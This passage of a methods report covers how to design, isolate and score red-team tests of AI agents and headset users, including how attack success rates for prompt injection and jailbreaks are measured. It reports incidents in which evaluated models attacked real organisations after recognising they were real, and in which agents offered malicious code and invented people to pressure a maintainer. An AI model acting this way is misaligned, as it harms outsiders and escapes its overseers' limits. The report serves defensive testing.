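| 4 | 9 ms | 21 | 40.1 seconds | Sooner |
| 5 | 25 ms | 28 | 34.6 seconds | Sooner |

The rescue rate was highest at 25 and 62 milliseconds, the two longest delays. Zhu and colleagues suggest that players adapted to the delay by starting rescues earlier. But first rescues came sooner only on the last three floors. If delay itself led teams to start earlier, 17 milliseconds should probably have had at least as much effect as 9. Instead, the first rescue came significantly sooner at 9 milliseconds (floor 4) but not at 17 (floor 2).

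Players could also have become better at coordinating the mission's steps as they played, even though they all received training. They had to find a weapon, reload it, defeat a set number of adversaries before each rescue, and hold a hand in front of the hostage until a progress bar filled. The number of adversaries rose with each rescue, and the bar filled faster if both players helped.

Suppose *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>3</sub> are a team's results on floors 1 and 3. Then, roughly,

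*y*<sub>3</sub> − *y*<sub>1</sub> = effect of practice + effect of the new layout + effect of the 62 ms delay.

The researchers put the same number and types of objects on each floor, but in different places. Each delay appeared on only one floor, so the data can't separate the effects of delay, floor and object layout.

Practice doesn't explain why teams made fewer rescues on floor 4 than on floor 3, or why players fired and reloaded more at delays of 17 and 25 milliseconds, on floors 2 and 5. Differences in layout or delay could have caused either result. The rescue counts rise with one exception whether they are arranged by floor or by delay, so we can't tell from the counts alone whether practice or delay explains the rise.

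Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order could have affected the results but doubt that familiarity alone explains them. They cite statistically significant differences between delays and the earlier rescues, which they interpret as a change of strategy. Neither point resolves the problem, because their statistical tests compare each team with itself, which removes differences between teams but not between floors, and players who had learned the game would also start rescues earlier.

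The researchers chose the fixed order to give every team the same configuration, and say that a random order would need many more participants. More teams would give more precise results, but they could have greatly reduced the bias with the teams they had. Five orders are enough to put each delay on each floor once, and two teams could have used each order, for a total of ten teams. The researchers could also have run a few teams with no added delay on any floor, to measure how much people improve with practice.

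### What people did and what they believed

A person can respond to a virtual object without thinking it is real. In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested four attacks and recorded both behaviour and belief. They first held three workshops with 12 experts in security and mixed reality, who proposed 36 attack scenarios. Of these, 29 involved confusion between virtual and physical objects, and the researchers sorted them into four types.

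Their definitions use π(*o*) for the physical object behind an object *o* that the user sees. In an injection attack, π(*o*) = ∅, so nothing physical is there. The attacker may copy something already in the room or add something new. In an overlay attack, virtual content changes the appearance of a physical object. If type(*o*) ≠ type(π(*o*)), the user sees a different kind of object, such as a flower pot in place of a bin. If the type is the same but the attributes differ, the user sees the right kind of object with altered details, such as a false logo on a real shirt.

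The researchers built one example of each type on an Apple Vision Pro and tested them on 26 people, who believed they were evaluating helpful applications.

| Attack | What participants saw | What they did | What they believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied object | Virtual copies of building blocks, which played an advert when touched | All 26 touched at least one copy | 22 took a copy for a real block at least once |
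| New object | A virtual wet-floor sign, table and stack of boxes along a walking route | 23 walked around at least one obstacle | Three took the obstacles for real |
| False type | Virtual flowers that made a bin look like a flower pot | 22 gave up on the task that needed the bin | 11 said they knew the flowers were virtual but assumed the pot was too |
| False attributes | Virtual logos, patterns or slogans on otherwise identical products | The virtual content influenced 22 or 23 people for each pair of products | Many knew the content was virtual but still used it to choose |

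Participants' behaviour with the blocks mostly matched their beliefs. The other four participants touched the copies out of curiosity or to check whether they were real. Most people avoided the obstacles despite knowing they were virtual. Some worried that an obstacle might hide a real object, and others found it easy to walk around. This behaviour is reasonable, but an attacker could use it to steer someone towards a hazard.

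This difference affects which defence a team should choose. A coloured outline around virtual objects might stop most people from reaching for a copied block, but it would probably help much less with the obstacles, because most participants already knew those were virtual.

The figures for belief are less certain than those for behaviour because researchers had to classify what participants said while thinking aloud during the tasks and in interviews afterwards. Someone who walked around a box and then realised it was virtual might later say they had known all along.

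### Can a study assume its control results?

Wang and colleagues ran no control trials without an attack. They argue that the results would have been obvious: nobody would abandon a task when the object they need is visible, nobody would detour on a clear path, and people would choose between identical products about equally. They also say that control trials would have doubled the session length and increased the risk of tiredness and motion sickness.

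The first assumption is reasonable for the bin, since it is very unlikely that anything close to 22 of 26 people would miss a visible one. It is less safe for weaker effects, such as that of the document tray the researchers disguised as a fruit basket. Seven people gave up on the task that needed the tray, but one or two people might have missed it even without the virtual fruit. Some participants had never used a headset, and the headset's camera image made even real objects look slightly unreal.

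People also rarely walk in a perfectly straight line, but ordinary wandering is unlikely to explain 23 detours. It is harder to tell whether the obstacles had to look realistic. Twenty people avoided obstacles they knew were virtual, so they might also have avoided a plain coloured box. Researchers could test this with an obviously virtual box, but not with a clear path.

The assumption is weakest for shopping. The products in each pair were physically identical, but their prices differed, and the attack made the more expensive one more attractive. Without the attack, most people might have chosen the cheaper one, in which case comparing their choices with a 50% baseline would understate the attack's effect.

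The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the virtual content influenced a person's choice or reasoning, whichever product they chose. In the T-shirt test, the content influenced 22 people, but only 19 of them preferred the expensive shirt. A baseline for choices can't show how often people would mention a logo or pattern when explaining an ordinary purchase.

The lack of a control also weakens the study's comparison of the four attacks. Wang and colleagues report that the most successful attacks, in shopping and walking, felt the most plausible and took the least effort. But choosing a T-shirt may always be easier than assembling blocks or tidying a desk. Ratings from unattacked versions of the same tasks would show how much of the difference came from the attacks. The claim that these attacks were the most successful is also doubtful, because they influenced 85% to 88% of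 participants, while 85% mistook a copied block for a real one and all of them touched one.

The worry about longer sessions is fair, but the researchers could have included controls without adding tasks. Each participant could have done two tasks under attack and two without, with the assignment reversed for half of them. Each task would then have had 13 attacked trials and 13 control trials. The estimates would have been less precise, but the study would have measured its baselines.

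### How people explain strange events

None of the participants in Wang and colleagues' study initially suspected an attack when something went wrong. When touching a block started an advert, seven people blamed a system bug and seven thought it was part of the experiment. Two others suggested an advert-funded application or a sponsor's joke. Wang and colleagues report that participants in Cheng and colleagues' earlier study also tended to blame anomalies on malfunctions.

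These explanations make sense for people testing unfamiliar equipment in a laboratory, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their cover story may have encouraged such explanations. Technicians who use the same headset every day might recognise unusual behaviour sooner, or might be so used to minor faults that they ignore it.

People may fail to recognise an attack even when warned. Sajid and colleagues told participants to expect attacks, yet more than half suspected none under spatial occlusion, and some blamed a fault, their own mistake or their partner. The studies used different attacks, headsets and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much the warning helped. A red team could measure this by warning half of its participants and recording both false alarms and correct suspicions.

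### A test for two technicians

At the plant, the red team builds four practice panels with valves that aren't connected to any pipes. The technicians consent to take part and get a full explanation afterwards. At each panel, two technicians wear headsets. One reads out the location of valve B, and the other closes it. The red team can shift one headset's anchor so that the label for valve B appears over valve A.

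The test has four conditions:

- A: both headsets show the labels correctly;
- B: the labels are shifted in one headset;
- C: the labels are shifted in both headsets;
- D: the labels are in the right places but have a different colour.

Condition D shows whether people become slower or more suspicious after any visible change. In condition B, the team shifts the reader's headset for half the pairs and the partner's headset for the other half, because the result may depend on who sees the false label.

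The team recruits 24 pairs and assigns six to each of these orders:

| Order | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each condition appears once on every panel, so neither practice nor an easy panel can favour one condition. Each condition comes immediately after every other condition exactly once, which balances short-lived effects of the previous job. A computer assigns pairs to the orders at random. The number of pairs should be a multiple of the number of orders. Sajid and colleagues' study used ten pairs, which can't be divided equally among three or four orders.

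Balancing the order doesn't remove lasting effects. A technician who discovers one shifted label may check every label from then on. The team therefore also compares results from the first panel alone, where no pair has met an earlier attack. Only six pairs see each condition there, so the team can detect only large differences. If lasting suspicion is common, the team should give each pair a single condition and recruit more pairs.

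The team records actions and beliefs separately. A technician might close the right valve because their partner objected, but still believe that their own label was correct, and could make the error when working alone. Video and sensors record which valve the technicians reach for, how long they take and whether they check with each other. After each panel, the technicians separately answer three questions: where they saw the label, whether anything seemed wrong, and what they think caused it. They answer the same questions after unattacked jobs, because the questions may make people suspicious.

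Each pair closes one valve on each panel, so 24 pairs produce 24 results per condition, even though 48 people took part. Partners influence each other, so counting them as independent would make the results look more precise than they are. The team should report how many pairs had both technicians notice the attack, how many had only one, and how many had neither. One technician noticing may be enough to stop the job, but only if that person speaks up.

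The team also needs a rule for pairs that never close a valve. In CAESAR, the statistics for rescue rate match an analysis of 11 teams, but those for time to first rescue match only eight. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The analysis may have excluded teams that rescued no one on a floor, because they had no first-rescue time to record. If so, it left out some of the teams that struggled most. The plant's team sets a limit of five minutes per panel and reports how many pairs reach the limit in each condition.

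The team also needs technicians who do the job alone, to find out whether having a partner makes it safer. In condition C, a pair may do no better than one person because both partners see the label over valve A.

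## Running trials safely and recording what happened

Technicians can close the wrong valve on the practice panels without doing any damage, and software tests need similar safeguards. An agent acting on false information may send an order, delete a record or contact a stranger, and the red team can't assume that these actions will affect only the test environment.

### Permission, isolation and stand-ins

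The team starts by getting written authorisation from the owner of every system it will touch. The plant's managers can approve an attack on their own planning agent, but not on the cloud service that hosts its model. The authorisation should name the systems, the dates, the permitted attacks and the people who can halt the test. It should also give a phone number so that outsiders, such as a supplier that notices strange traffic, can reach someone quickly.

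The team then builds a copy of the system with its own accounts, which hold no real passwords and can't spend money or change the live plan. Telling the agent to stay offline is useful but doesn't isolate it, so a firewall outside the agent's control blocks every connection except the few the test needs, such as the one to the language model.

The team replaces anything that could cause damage with a harmless stand-in. A command to close a valve goes to a simulator, which logs it and returns the usual confirmation, because an agent that gets an error may try another route. Emails go to a mailbox that the team owns. The team should invent any personal data and include a unique marker in it, so that they can recognise the data if it turns up somewhere else.

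### Why the team must check the isolation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes "capture-the-flag" exercises that seemed to be isolated but weren't. Anthropic's models had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. CyberScoop reports that Irregular has also described the access as unintentional.

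Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. Four involved the same company, whose website had the same name as the fictional target. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. A team can avoid this accident by giving invented organisations addresses that nobody can register, such as those ending in ".test".

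The models mostly treated what they found as part of the exercise, as the prompt had led them to. But in all four runs against that company, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and continued anyway. In a separate incident, a newer model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled incidents can't show that newer models behave better. A red team shouldn't rely on an agent to notice that the isolation has failed.

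Searching the records afterwards is not a reliable safeguard either. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first review had missed because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a summary of the September findings, the runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so someone who read the logs only at the end could have been a day too late.

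The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

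AISI gives several causes. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, the prompt mistakenly implied that the task had no solution within the permitted scope, although agents also overstepped in runs with the right instructions. The monitoring was also too general. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI learned of them on the 28th, when its security team noticed unusual traffic. It shut down every run within about an hour.

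The 122 runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website and later agents found and used them. The 10 runs with such behaviour therefore don't establish an 8% chance of it.

Both cases suggest checks for the plant's team. Before the first trial, a team member logs in to the agent's machine with the agent's own account and tries every available route out of the test environment, including email, software downloads and any tool that fetches web pages for the agent. All of these attempts should fail, but the permitted connection to the model should work. If it doesn't, the other failures might only mean that the machine is disconnected. The team does this check in person, even if a partner runs the environment, and repeats it after every change to the set-up. The prompt should also state which systems are in scope, which the team can do without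 revealing the attack. Anthropic thinks such a statement would probably have prevented its incidents.

### From the pilot to the next trial

The pilot is a short rehearsal on practice scenarios, and its results are left out of the findings. The team uses it to confirm that the attack arrives, the stand-ins respond and the logs are complete. The team also confirms that an agent can finish the task by the intended route, a check that AISI has now added to its evaluations. Someone should then order a stop without warning and time how long all the agents and headsets take to halt.

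The stop conditions should separate problems that end one trial from those that end the whole test. If a headset's display freezes, the team abandons that trial. The team stops the whole test if an agent connects to anything not on the permitted list, a command reaches the working plant, marked data appears outside the test, or someone gets hurt. A monitor should cut the connection automatically and then alert a person, because an agent can do a lot while someone reads an alert. The person who decides when to stop shouldn't also be responsible for finishing on schedule. After an emergency stop, the team preserves the machines as evidence and contacts anyone the agent may have affected.

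Between ordinary trials, the team restores the whole system from a saved copy, because deleting only the files it knows about could miss others an agent may have created. In tests that delay messages, the team also has to empty the message queue, because an update the red team is still holding when one trial ends may arrive during the next and change its result.

To check that a reset leaves nothing behind, the team places a harmless, unique phrase in the assistant's memory during a practice trial, resets the system, and searches the files, memory, shared plan and message queue for the phrase. The team also asks a new session about it and compares the list of accounts and scheduled tasks with the saved copy. These checks would not detect something an agent had left on an outside website. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what its agents had left there.

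### Protecting the people in the test

An ethics committee, which many universities call an institutional review board, should review the plan before the team recruits anyone. The committee considers whether the knowledge the study is likely to produce justifies the risks, and whether the study needs deception. A company without one could ask a partner university to review the plan.

Deception complicates consent, because participants who know in advance which label will be false can't show how they would respond if they didn't know. Wang and colleagues kept up their cover story until the end of each session, but their participants had agreed in writing to the recording and the collection of spatial data, and knew that the headset might cause discomfort. The plant's team can do the same by hiding the attack but never a physical risk. Its participants are also employees, who may find it hard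 to refuse a request from their managers, so the managers shouldn't learn who declined or how any individual performed.

Wang and colleagues cleared the walking area of real hazards, and an experimenter accompanied each walking participant. At the plant, each technician should have a supervisor who wears no headset and has no other task. The technician also needs a way to hide all virtual content at once, which Wang and colleagues discussed with their participants as "Escape to Reality".

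Motion sickness is a particular concern when the attack delays the display, because the scene then lags behind the wearer's head. Wang and colleagues excluded people with a history of severe motion sickness or sensitivity to light. This protects participants, but the results may not apply to the people most affected by a faulty display. Participants in Zhu and colleagues' two-hour sessions had two ten-minute breaks without the headset. Only 10 of the 22 answered an optional survey the next day, and one of them reported a headache. The other 12 may have felt fine or too ill to reply, so the survey is weak evidence of how common after-effects are. The plant's team should ask everyone about symptoms before they leave, and keep technicians away from live equipment until any symptoms have passed.

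Participants must be able to withdraw at any time without giving a reason or losing their pay. If one technician in a pair withdraws, the session ends for both, and both get the full payment. Otherwise each might feel pressure to continue for the other's sake.

In the debriefing, Wang and colleagues described each attack and assured participants that any difficulties came from its design, not their ability. They also asked participants to keep the details confidential so that later participants wouldn't be forewarned. Technicians who share a shift may not manage this, so the plant's team should hold the sessions close together and ask each technician at the end what they had already heard. The team should also let people withdraw their data once they know the real purpose, and make sure nobody goes back to work still believing a false label.

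### What to log

A good log lets someone outside the team reconstruct a trial without asking anyone what happened. For each trial, the plant's team records:

- **Versions:** the software, headset and exact model versions, with the date, because a company that hosts a model may change it without changing its name.
- **Prompts and settings:** the full text of every prompt, including hidden instructions, and the tools and permissions available to each agent.
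- **Random seed:** the number that starts the model's random choices, if the model's provider offers one. Even the same seed may not reproduce an answer exactly, so the team also saves the answer.
- **Messages:** what each participant sent and received, with both times, including messages that the red team held or altered.
- **Views and states:** the exact input to each agent, video from each headset, the position of each anchor, and the version of the plan that each participant had.
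- **The attack:** its type and strength, and when it started, reached its target and ended.
- **Actions:** tool calls, spoken directions, valve movements, and any attempt to check or correct something.
- **Problems:** faults, stops, withdrawals and exclusions, with the reason and the name of the person who decided.

The team should give missing data its own code, because an analyst might otherwise mistake a missing answer for a low rating. In Zhu and colleagues' questionnaires, for example, answers ran from 1 to 7 and a default value of 0 marked an invalid response. Zhu and colleagues also note that patterns of head and eye movement may identify a person, so removing names doesn't make logs of those movements anonymous. The team should restrict access to the logs and set a date for deleting them.

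### When clocks disagree

Each device stamps events with its own clock. Suppose the headset's clock is three seconds fast and the server's is correct. The red team sends a false label, and the technician reaches for valve A:

| Event | True time | Recorded time | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technician reaches for valve A | 10:00:04 | 10:00:07 | Headset |
| The server sends the false label | 10:00:05 | 10:00:05 | Server |
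| The headset displays the false label | 10:00:06 | 10:00:09 | Headset |

The technician reached two seconds before the label appeared. The third row shows this order correctly because the headset recorded both the display and the reach on its own clock. An analyst who compares the reach with the sending time instead will wrongly conclude that the technician responded to the label within two seconds. The team should therefore log the arrival of an attack on the same device that records the response.

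To compare events across devices, the team has to measure the difference between their clocks. The server sends a message at *t*<sub>1</sub>, the headset receives it at *t*<sub>2</sub> and replies at *t*<sub>3</sub>, and the server receives the reply at *t*<sub>4</sub>, with each device using its own clock. The headset is then ahead by about

[(*t*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>) + (*t*<sub>3</sub> − *t*<sub>4</sub>)] / 2.

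With times of 0.00, 3.05, 3.06 and 0.11 seconds, the formula gives (3.05 + 2.95)/2 = 3.00 seconds. It assumes that the message takes equally long in each direction, and the error is half of any difference. If the red team is delaying the link that carries the clock messages by two minutes in one direction, the estimate will be wrong by one minute. The team should send the clock messages by another route, or measure before the attack begins. It should measure again at the end of the session, because clocks drift.

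Zhu and colleagues aligned the times of attacks, actions, questionnaire answers and first-person video. A team can check video timing simply by flashing a light in view of every camera at the start and end of each session. If two events are closer together than the remaining clock error, the team should record their order as unknown.

### Marking trials as invalid

Some trials will go wrong for reasons unrelated to the claim. If the team decides which ones to discard after seeing the outcomes, it can change the result without meaning to, because a surprising outcome invites a search for faults and an expected one doesn't. The rules should therefore depend on what happened to the test, and they belong in the plan that the team registers in advance. The plant's team uses these:

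| What happened | Decision |
|---|---|
| The update arrived on time in a trial that was meant to delay it | Invalid; repeat the trial |
| The recording of the technician's question didn't play | Invalid; repeat the trial |
| The assistant crashed while the update was late | Valid; record that it gave no answer |
| The clock error was too large | Keep the direction it gave, but leave out the response time |
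| A participant withdrew | Record the withdrawal and its condition; use the data only with permission |
| An agent made a forbidden connection | Stop the test and report the incident, whatever the assistant answered |

A crash is the easiest outcome to misclassify because it looks like an equipment fault even though the delay may have caused it. Discarding such trials would hide one of the attack's effects, so the team keeps a trial if the cause of the crash is unclear.

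As with repeated trials, whoever applies the rules for deciding whether a trial is valid sees only the logs needed to check the set-up. The same rules apply to control trials, where a broken recording is just as much of a problem. The team keeps the data from invalid trials and counts those trials separately for each condition. If 20 attacked trials are invalid but only two control trials are, the attack may be causing the faults.

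When the team can't repeat invalid trials, it can report the lowest and highest failure rates those trials could have led to, so that managers can see whether the missing results could change their decision. Suppose 20 of 200 attacked trials are invalid and the assistant gives the wrong direction in 30 of the other 180, a rate of 16.7%. Over all 200 trials, the rate would be 15% if none of the invalid trials had produced a wrong direction and 25% if all of them had.

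Experimenters also need a rule for when teams run out of time. When some teams did not finish the second mission, Zhu and colleagues dropped it for every team, which treated the teams alike but discarded the work of those that had completed it. If they had announced beforehand that they would analyse the mission only if every team finished it, readers could be sure that the results did not influence the decision.

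## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

After setting aside the invalid trials, the plant's team has to score the rest. Two teams could watch the same trials and report very different attack success rates, because "success" can mean any of several points between the arrival of false content and real damage.

### Five stages of success

Suppose an attacker sends the assistant a false update that names valve A. The table shows invented results for 100 trials.

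| Stage | What happens at the plant | Trials that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Content delivered | The false update appears in the assistant's input | 95 |
| Content accepted | The assistant's record of the plan changes to valve A | 60 |
| Agent action changed | The assistant directs the technician to A | 40 |
| User action changed | The technician closes A | 12 |
| Harm caused | The closure ruins a batch of chemicals | 3 |

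A report could accurately give the attack success rate as 95%, 40% or 3%, depending on which stage counts as success. It should therefore name that stage and, where possible, give the number of trials that reached each stage. Here, 28 of the 40 wrong directions didn't lead a technician to close valve A, and the managers would want to know why.

Researchers who test web agents, which operate a browser for a user, define a successful attack in different ways. Under the scoring rules in *Divide and Inject* (2026), the agent must perform the attacker's action on the right target, so merely reading malicious content doesn't count. A scoring prompt in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts any step towards the attacker's goal, even a promise to pursue it. This suits a search for promising attacks, because near misses are worth developing, but it would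 be a poor measure of completed attacks. According to *SPIDES* (2026), one evaluation in the DoomArena test suite counts an attack as successful once the agent opens a site that the attacker controls.

*MUZZLE* (2026) uses a middle category, "partial", for attacks in which the agent adopts the attacker's goal but doesn't complete it. It also separates failed attacks in which the agent received the malicious instruction but ignored it from those in which the instruction never arrived or arrived cut short. Only the first kind is evidence that the agent can resist the attack.

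When testing headset users, scoring has to separate what people do from what they believe, because most people in Wang and colleagues' study avoided obstacles they knew were virtual. An attack can also affect a user without causing a wrong action. One of Sajid and colleagues' participants spent four minutes trying to move a virtual object before making a new one.

Even a test that checks for harm covers only the harms its designers thought of. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) studies known website flaws and is unrelated to He and colleagues' similarly named attack. It checks for security consequences defined in advance and acknowledges that these don't cover every possible harm.

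### What a decoy click shows

For safety, the phone study by Li, Geng and colleagues used its harmless decoy as the only target and included no password theft, payments or other harmful actions. A click on the decoy is evidence that the attack redirected the agent, because the agent pressed the attacker's button when the user had asked for something else.

An attacker who wanted money would still need the agent to open a payment page, enter an amount and confirm it, and the agent, the user or the bank might stop the payment at any step. If half of the redirected agents went on to pay, the study's 67.2% average would fall to a payment rate of about 34%, but nobody has measured that share. Where one press is enough to do harm, such as granting an app access to the user's contacts, the decoy rate may better estimate how often an attack would succeed. But an agent might still be warier of a button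 openly labelled as granting access.

Other researchers test the later steps. *ceLLMate* (2025) uses 12 scripts that pursue an attacker's goals on GitLab, a site for sharing code, as if the attacker already controlled the agent. This tests whether browser restrictions can stop the harm, but not how often an attacker could gain control. One measure in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) is how often an agent's plan includes a step that acts on an element the attacker inserted. The researchers report this as the attack success rate for an undefended agent, but as the rate of permission requests for an agent with their defence, because the action has not yet gone ahead.

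Counting a click as a successful attack also requires a comparison without the false messages, which the phone study lacked. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included one for web agents by keeping the risky part of some pages, such as a credit-card field in a course-selection form, but adding no malicious text. One agent, SeeAct, took the unsafe action in 50.0% of these tasks and in 49.4% of those with injected instructions. The instructions don't seem to have increased unsafe actions, so the 49.4% mostly measures how often the agent acts unsafely without them.

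### Refusals and partial successes

The plant's original test, in which the true update arrives late, counts an attack as successful if the assistant directs the technician to valve A after the plan has changed. The team still has to decide how this applies to awkward answers, and it writes these rules before the first trial:

| What the assistant does | Did the attack succeed? | What else the team records |
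|---|---|---|
| Says "close valve A" and corrects itself ten seconds later | Yes | A recovery |
| Says "valve A, unless the plan has changed" | Yes | A warning |
| Says "check the plan before you close anything" | No | A refusal to give a direction |
| Says "close valve C" | No | A different wrong direction |
| Crashes | No | No answer |

The second answer counts as a successful attack because the technician can't tell whether the plan has changed and may act on the only valve it names. Closing valve C wasn't the attacker's goal but could be just as dangerous, so the managers need to see that count too. Two people apply the rules to all 200 attacked trials, without knowing which condition each answer came from, and find that the assistant failed in 36 of them (18%).

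A single yes-or-no score would hide much of this detail. *AgentArmor* (2025) has its judge choose one of four labels: no effect, some of the attacker's actions, all of the actions but with wrong details, and the full attack. An agent that makes the attacker's transfer but gets the account number wrong receives the third label, although the user may still lose the money. *SecureWebArena* (2025) scores an agent's reasoning, behaviour and outcomes separately. Teams that use several labels should decide in advance which ones count towards the main attack success rate.

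Refusals need to be counted separately because attacks can also fail for other reasons. In *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), 149 attacks on the web agent Agent-E failed. The agent refused in 111 of them, and the other 38 ended in timeouts, blocks or invalid results. A report that credited all 149 failures to the agent's caution would be wrong in about a quarter of cases.

### Agents too weak to fall for an attack

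An agent that can't find the "buy" button will never buy the wrong thing. The phone study left out one very weak combination of agent and model for this reason, while Wu and colleagues dealt with the problem task by task. For each attack, they wrote an ordinary task that needed the same interaction. If an attack told the agent to download a malicious file, for example, the matching task was to click the download button on a clean page. They then sorted the results into three groups:

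- attack success: the agent took the unsafe action;
- defence success: it didn't take the unsafe action but completed the ordinary task;
- capability failure: it did neither.

They excluded capability failures from the attack success rate and separately reported the share of tasks that weren't capability failures, which they call the task completion rate. The table gives averages across seven language models for two of the agents. The last column, calculated for this report by multiplying the other two, is approximately the rate they would have reported if they had counted every task.

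| Agent | Attack success without capability failures | Task completion | Attack success over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 20.2% | 61.3% | 12% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 42.0% | 85.3% | 36% |

Agent-E is less vulnerable by either measure, but counting every task makes it look considerably safer than it is on tasks it can do.

This correction can also make the success rate too high, because it removes unsuccessful attacks where the agent failed the ordinary task but keeps every successful attack. Suppose an attack succeeds in 20 of 100 tasks, and the agent fails half of the ordinary tasks at random. The correction removes 40 of the 80 unsuccessful attacks and none of the successful ones, so the rate rises to 20 in 60, or 33%. Removing every task whose ordinary version failed would leave about 10 successes in 50, or 20%. Wu and colleagues repeated their analysis with the capability failures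 relabelled in extreme ways and still found that both the agent software and the model affected security. That supports their main conclusion, though the individual percentages could still be too high.

For this reason, a report should give the attack success rate with its denominator, along with task completion, including completion under attack. Suppose two versions of the plant's assistant each send technicians to valve A in 36 of 200 attacked trials. In the other 164 trials, the first version always names the right valve, while the second refuses to answer in 150. Both have the same attack success rate, but only the first is much use during an attack.

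### How repeated runs change the rate

The phone study's rule, which required two successes in three runs, also affects its success rate. Suppose each run succeeds independently with probability *p*. Exactly two successes can happen in three ways, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and three successes have probability *p*³. The chance of at least two is therefore

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

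The table compares this rule with two others.

| Chance of success in one run | All three runs | At least two of three | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7% | 21.6% | 65.7% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 64.8% | 93.6% |

Requiring two successes lowers success rates that are under 50% and raises those that are over 50%, which exaggerates the difference between weak and strong attacks. Counting an attack as successful if any run succeeds always favours the attacker, and the advantage grows with the number of runs. *The Agent in the Middle* uses this rule, and warns that success in one repetition doesn't mean the attack works consistently.

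These conversions apply only when the attack has the same chance of success on every task. If that were true in the phone study, its 67.2% would correspond to about 62% per run. If the attack instead always worked on some tasks and never on others, the rate per run would also be 67.2%. Readers would need the individual results to know which figure is closer to the actual rate per run.

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times. Most attacks rarely worked, but some succeeded often. A single run could easily have misclassified an attack, since a weak one sometimes works and a strong one sometimes fails. Two sets of attacks can also have the same average success rate but pose different risks. If every attack in one set works 10% of the time, trying any one of them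 ten times gives a 65% chance of at least one success. If a tenth of the attacks in another set always work and the rest never do, trying a randomly chosen attack ten times still gives only a 10% chance.

The right rule depends on the threat model. Counting a scenario as a successful attack if any attempt works suits an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed. The valve attacker gets one attempt, so the plant's team reports the share of individual trials in which the system failed. It also reports how the failures were spread over its 40 scenarios, each run five times under attack. The 36 failures could all come from eight scenarios or occur once each in 36. The share of scenarios with at least one failure would be 20% in the first case and 90% in the second.

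### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial is an estimate for future patients. If a new drug's two-year survival rate were higher than an old drug's three-year rate, that wouldn't show the new drug was better, however many patients were in the trial, because the two rates measure different things.

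Their argument gives three questions to ask before comparing two rates:

- Do both tests mean the same thing by success?
- Do they draw on comparable attack goals, with the same access and number of attempts?
- Do the test materials and the judge accurately measure what each test claims to measure?

The first two concern what the researchers call conceptual coherence, and the third concerns measurement validity. Their examples come from jailbreaking, or getting a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse.

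In one earlier study, a method called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for another called GCG. For each request, Generation Exploitation produced 392 responses under 49 different settings, and a scoring model selected the most promising one. GCG produced one response for the judge. With 392 attempts, a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup> ≈ 0.98). The gap therefore doesn't show that Generation Exploitation is the better method. A fairer test would also have tried 392 of the 500 versions of each prompt that GCG generated along the way.

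Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment with the same 100 requests and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed at around 20% under most settings. But when they counted an attack as successful if any of 49 responses was harmful, the success rate rose as they made the model's output more random. Much of the apparent effect of the settings came from counting the best of many attempts.

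They also took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods and sent each one 50 times without a jailbreak. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that the comparison's best method scored on the same model, Llama 2. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't reliable, but most of the other methods scored below 60%. Llama 2 is an old model, and these percentages won't apply to current ones, but repeated attempts give a request more chances to succeed on any system whose answers vary.

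The same 160 requests also failed the test of valid measurement, because many weren't harmful, and a high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules in one case, clearly wouldn't in two, and was borderline in seven.

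This argument rules out some comparisons between agents and people. Phone agents selected the decoy in 67.2% of tasks, and 85% of Wang and colleagues' participants mistook a virtual block for a real one. These figures don't show that people are easier to fool, because the tests differ in what they count, what the attacker did and how often each participant could be misled. Using the same procedure for both wouldn't be enough to make the results comparable, and isn't always necessary. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test of toxic speech in Canada needs one definition but different materials in English and French. Similarly, the plant could score the assistant by what it says and technicians by what they touch, provided both scores show who chose valve A.

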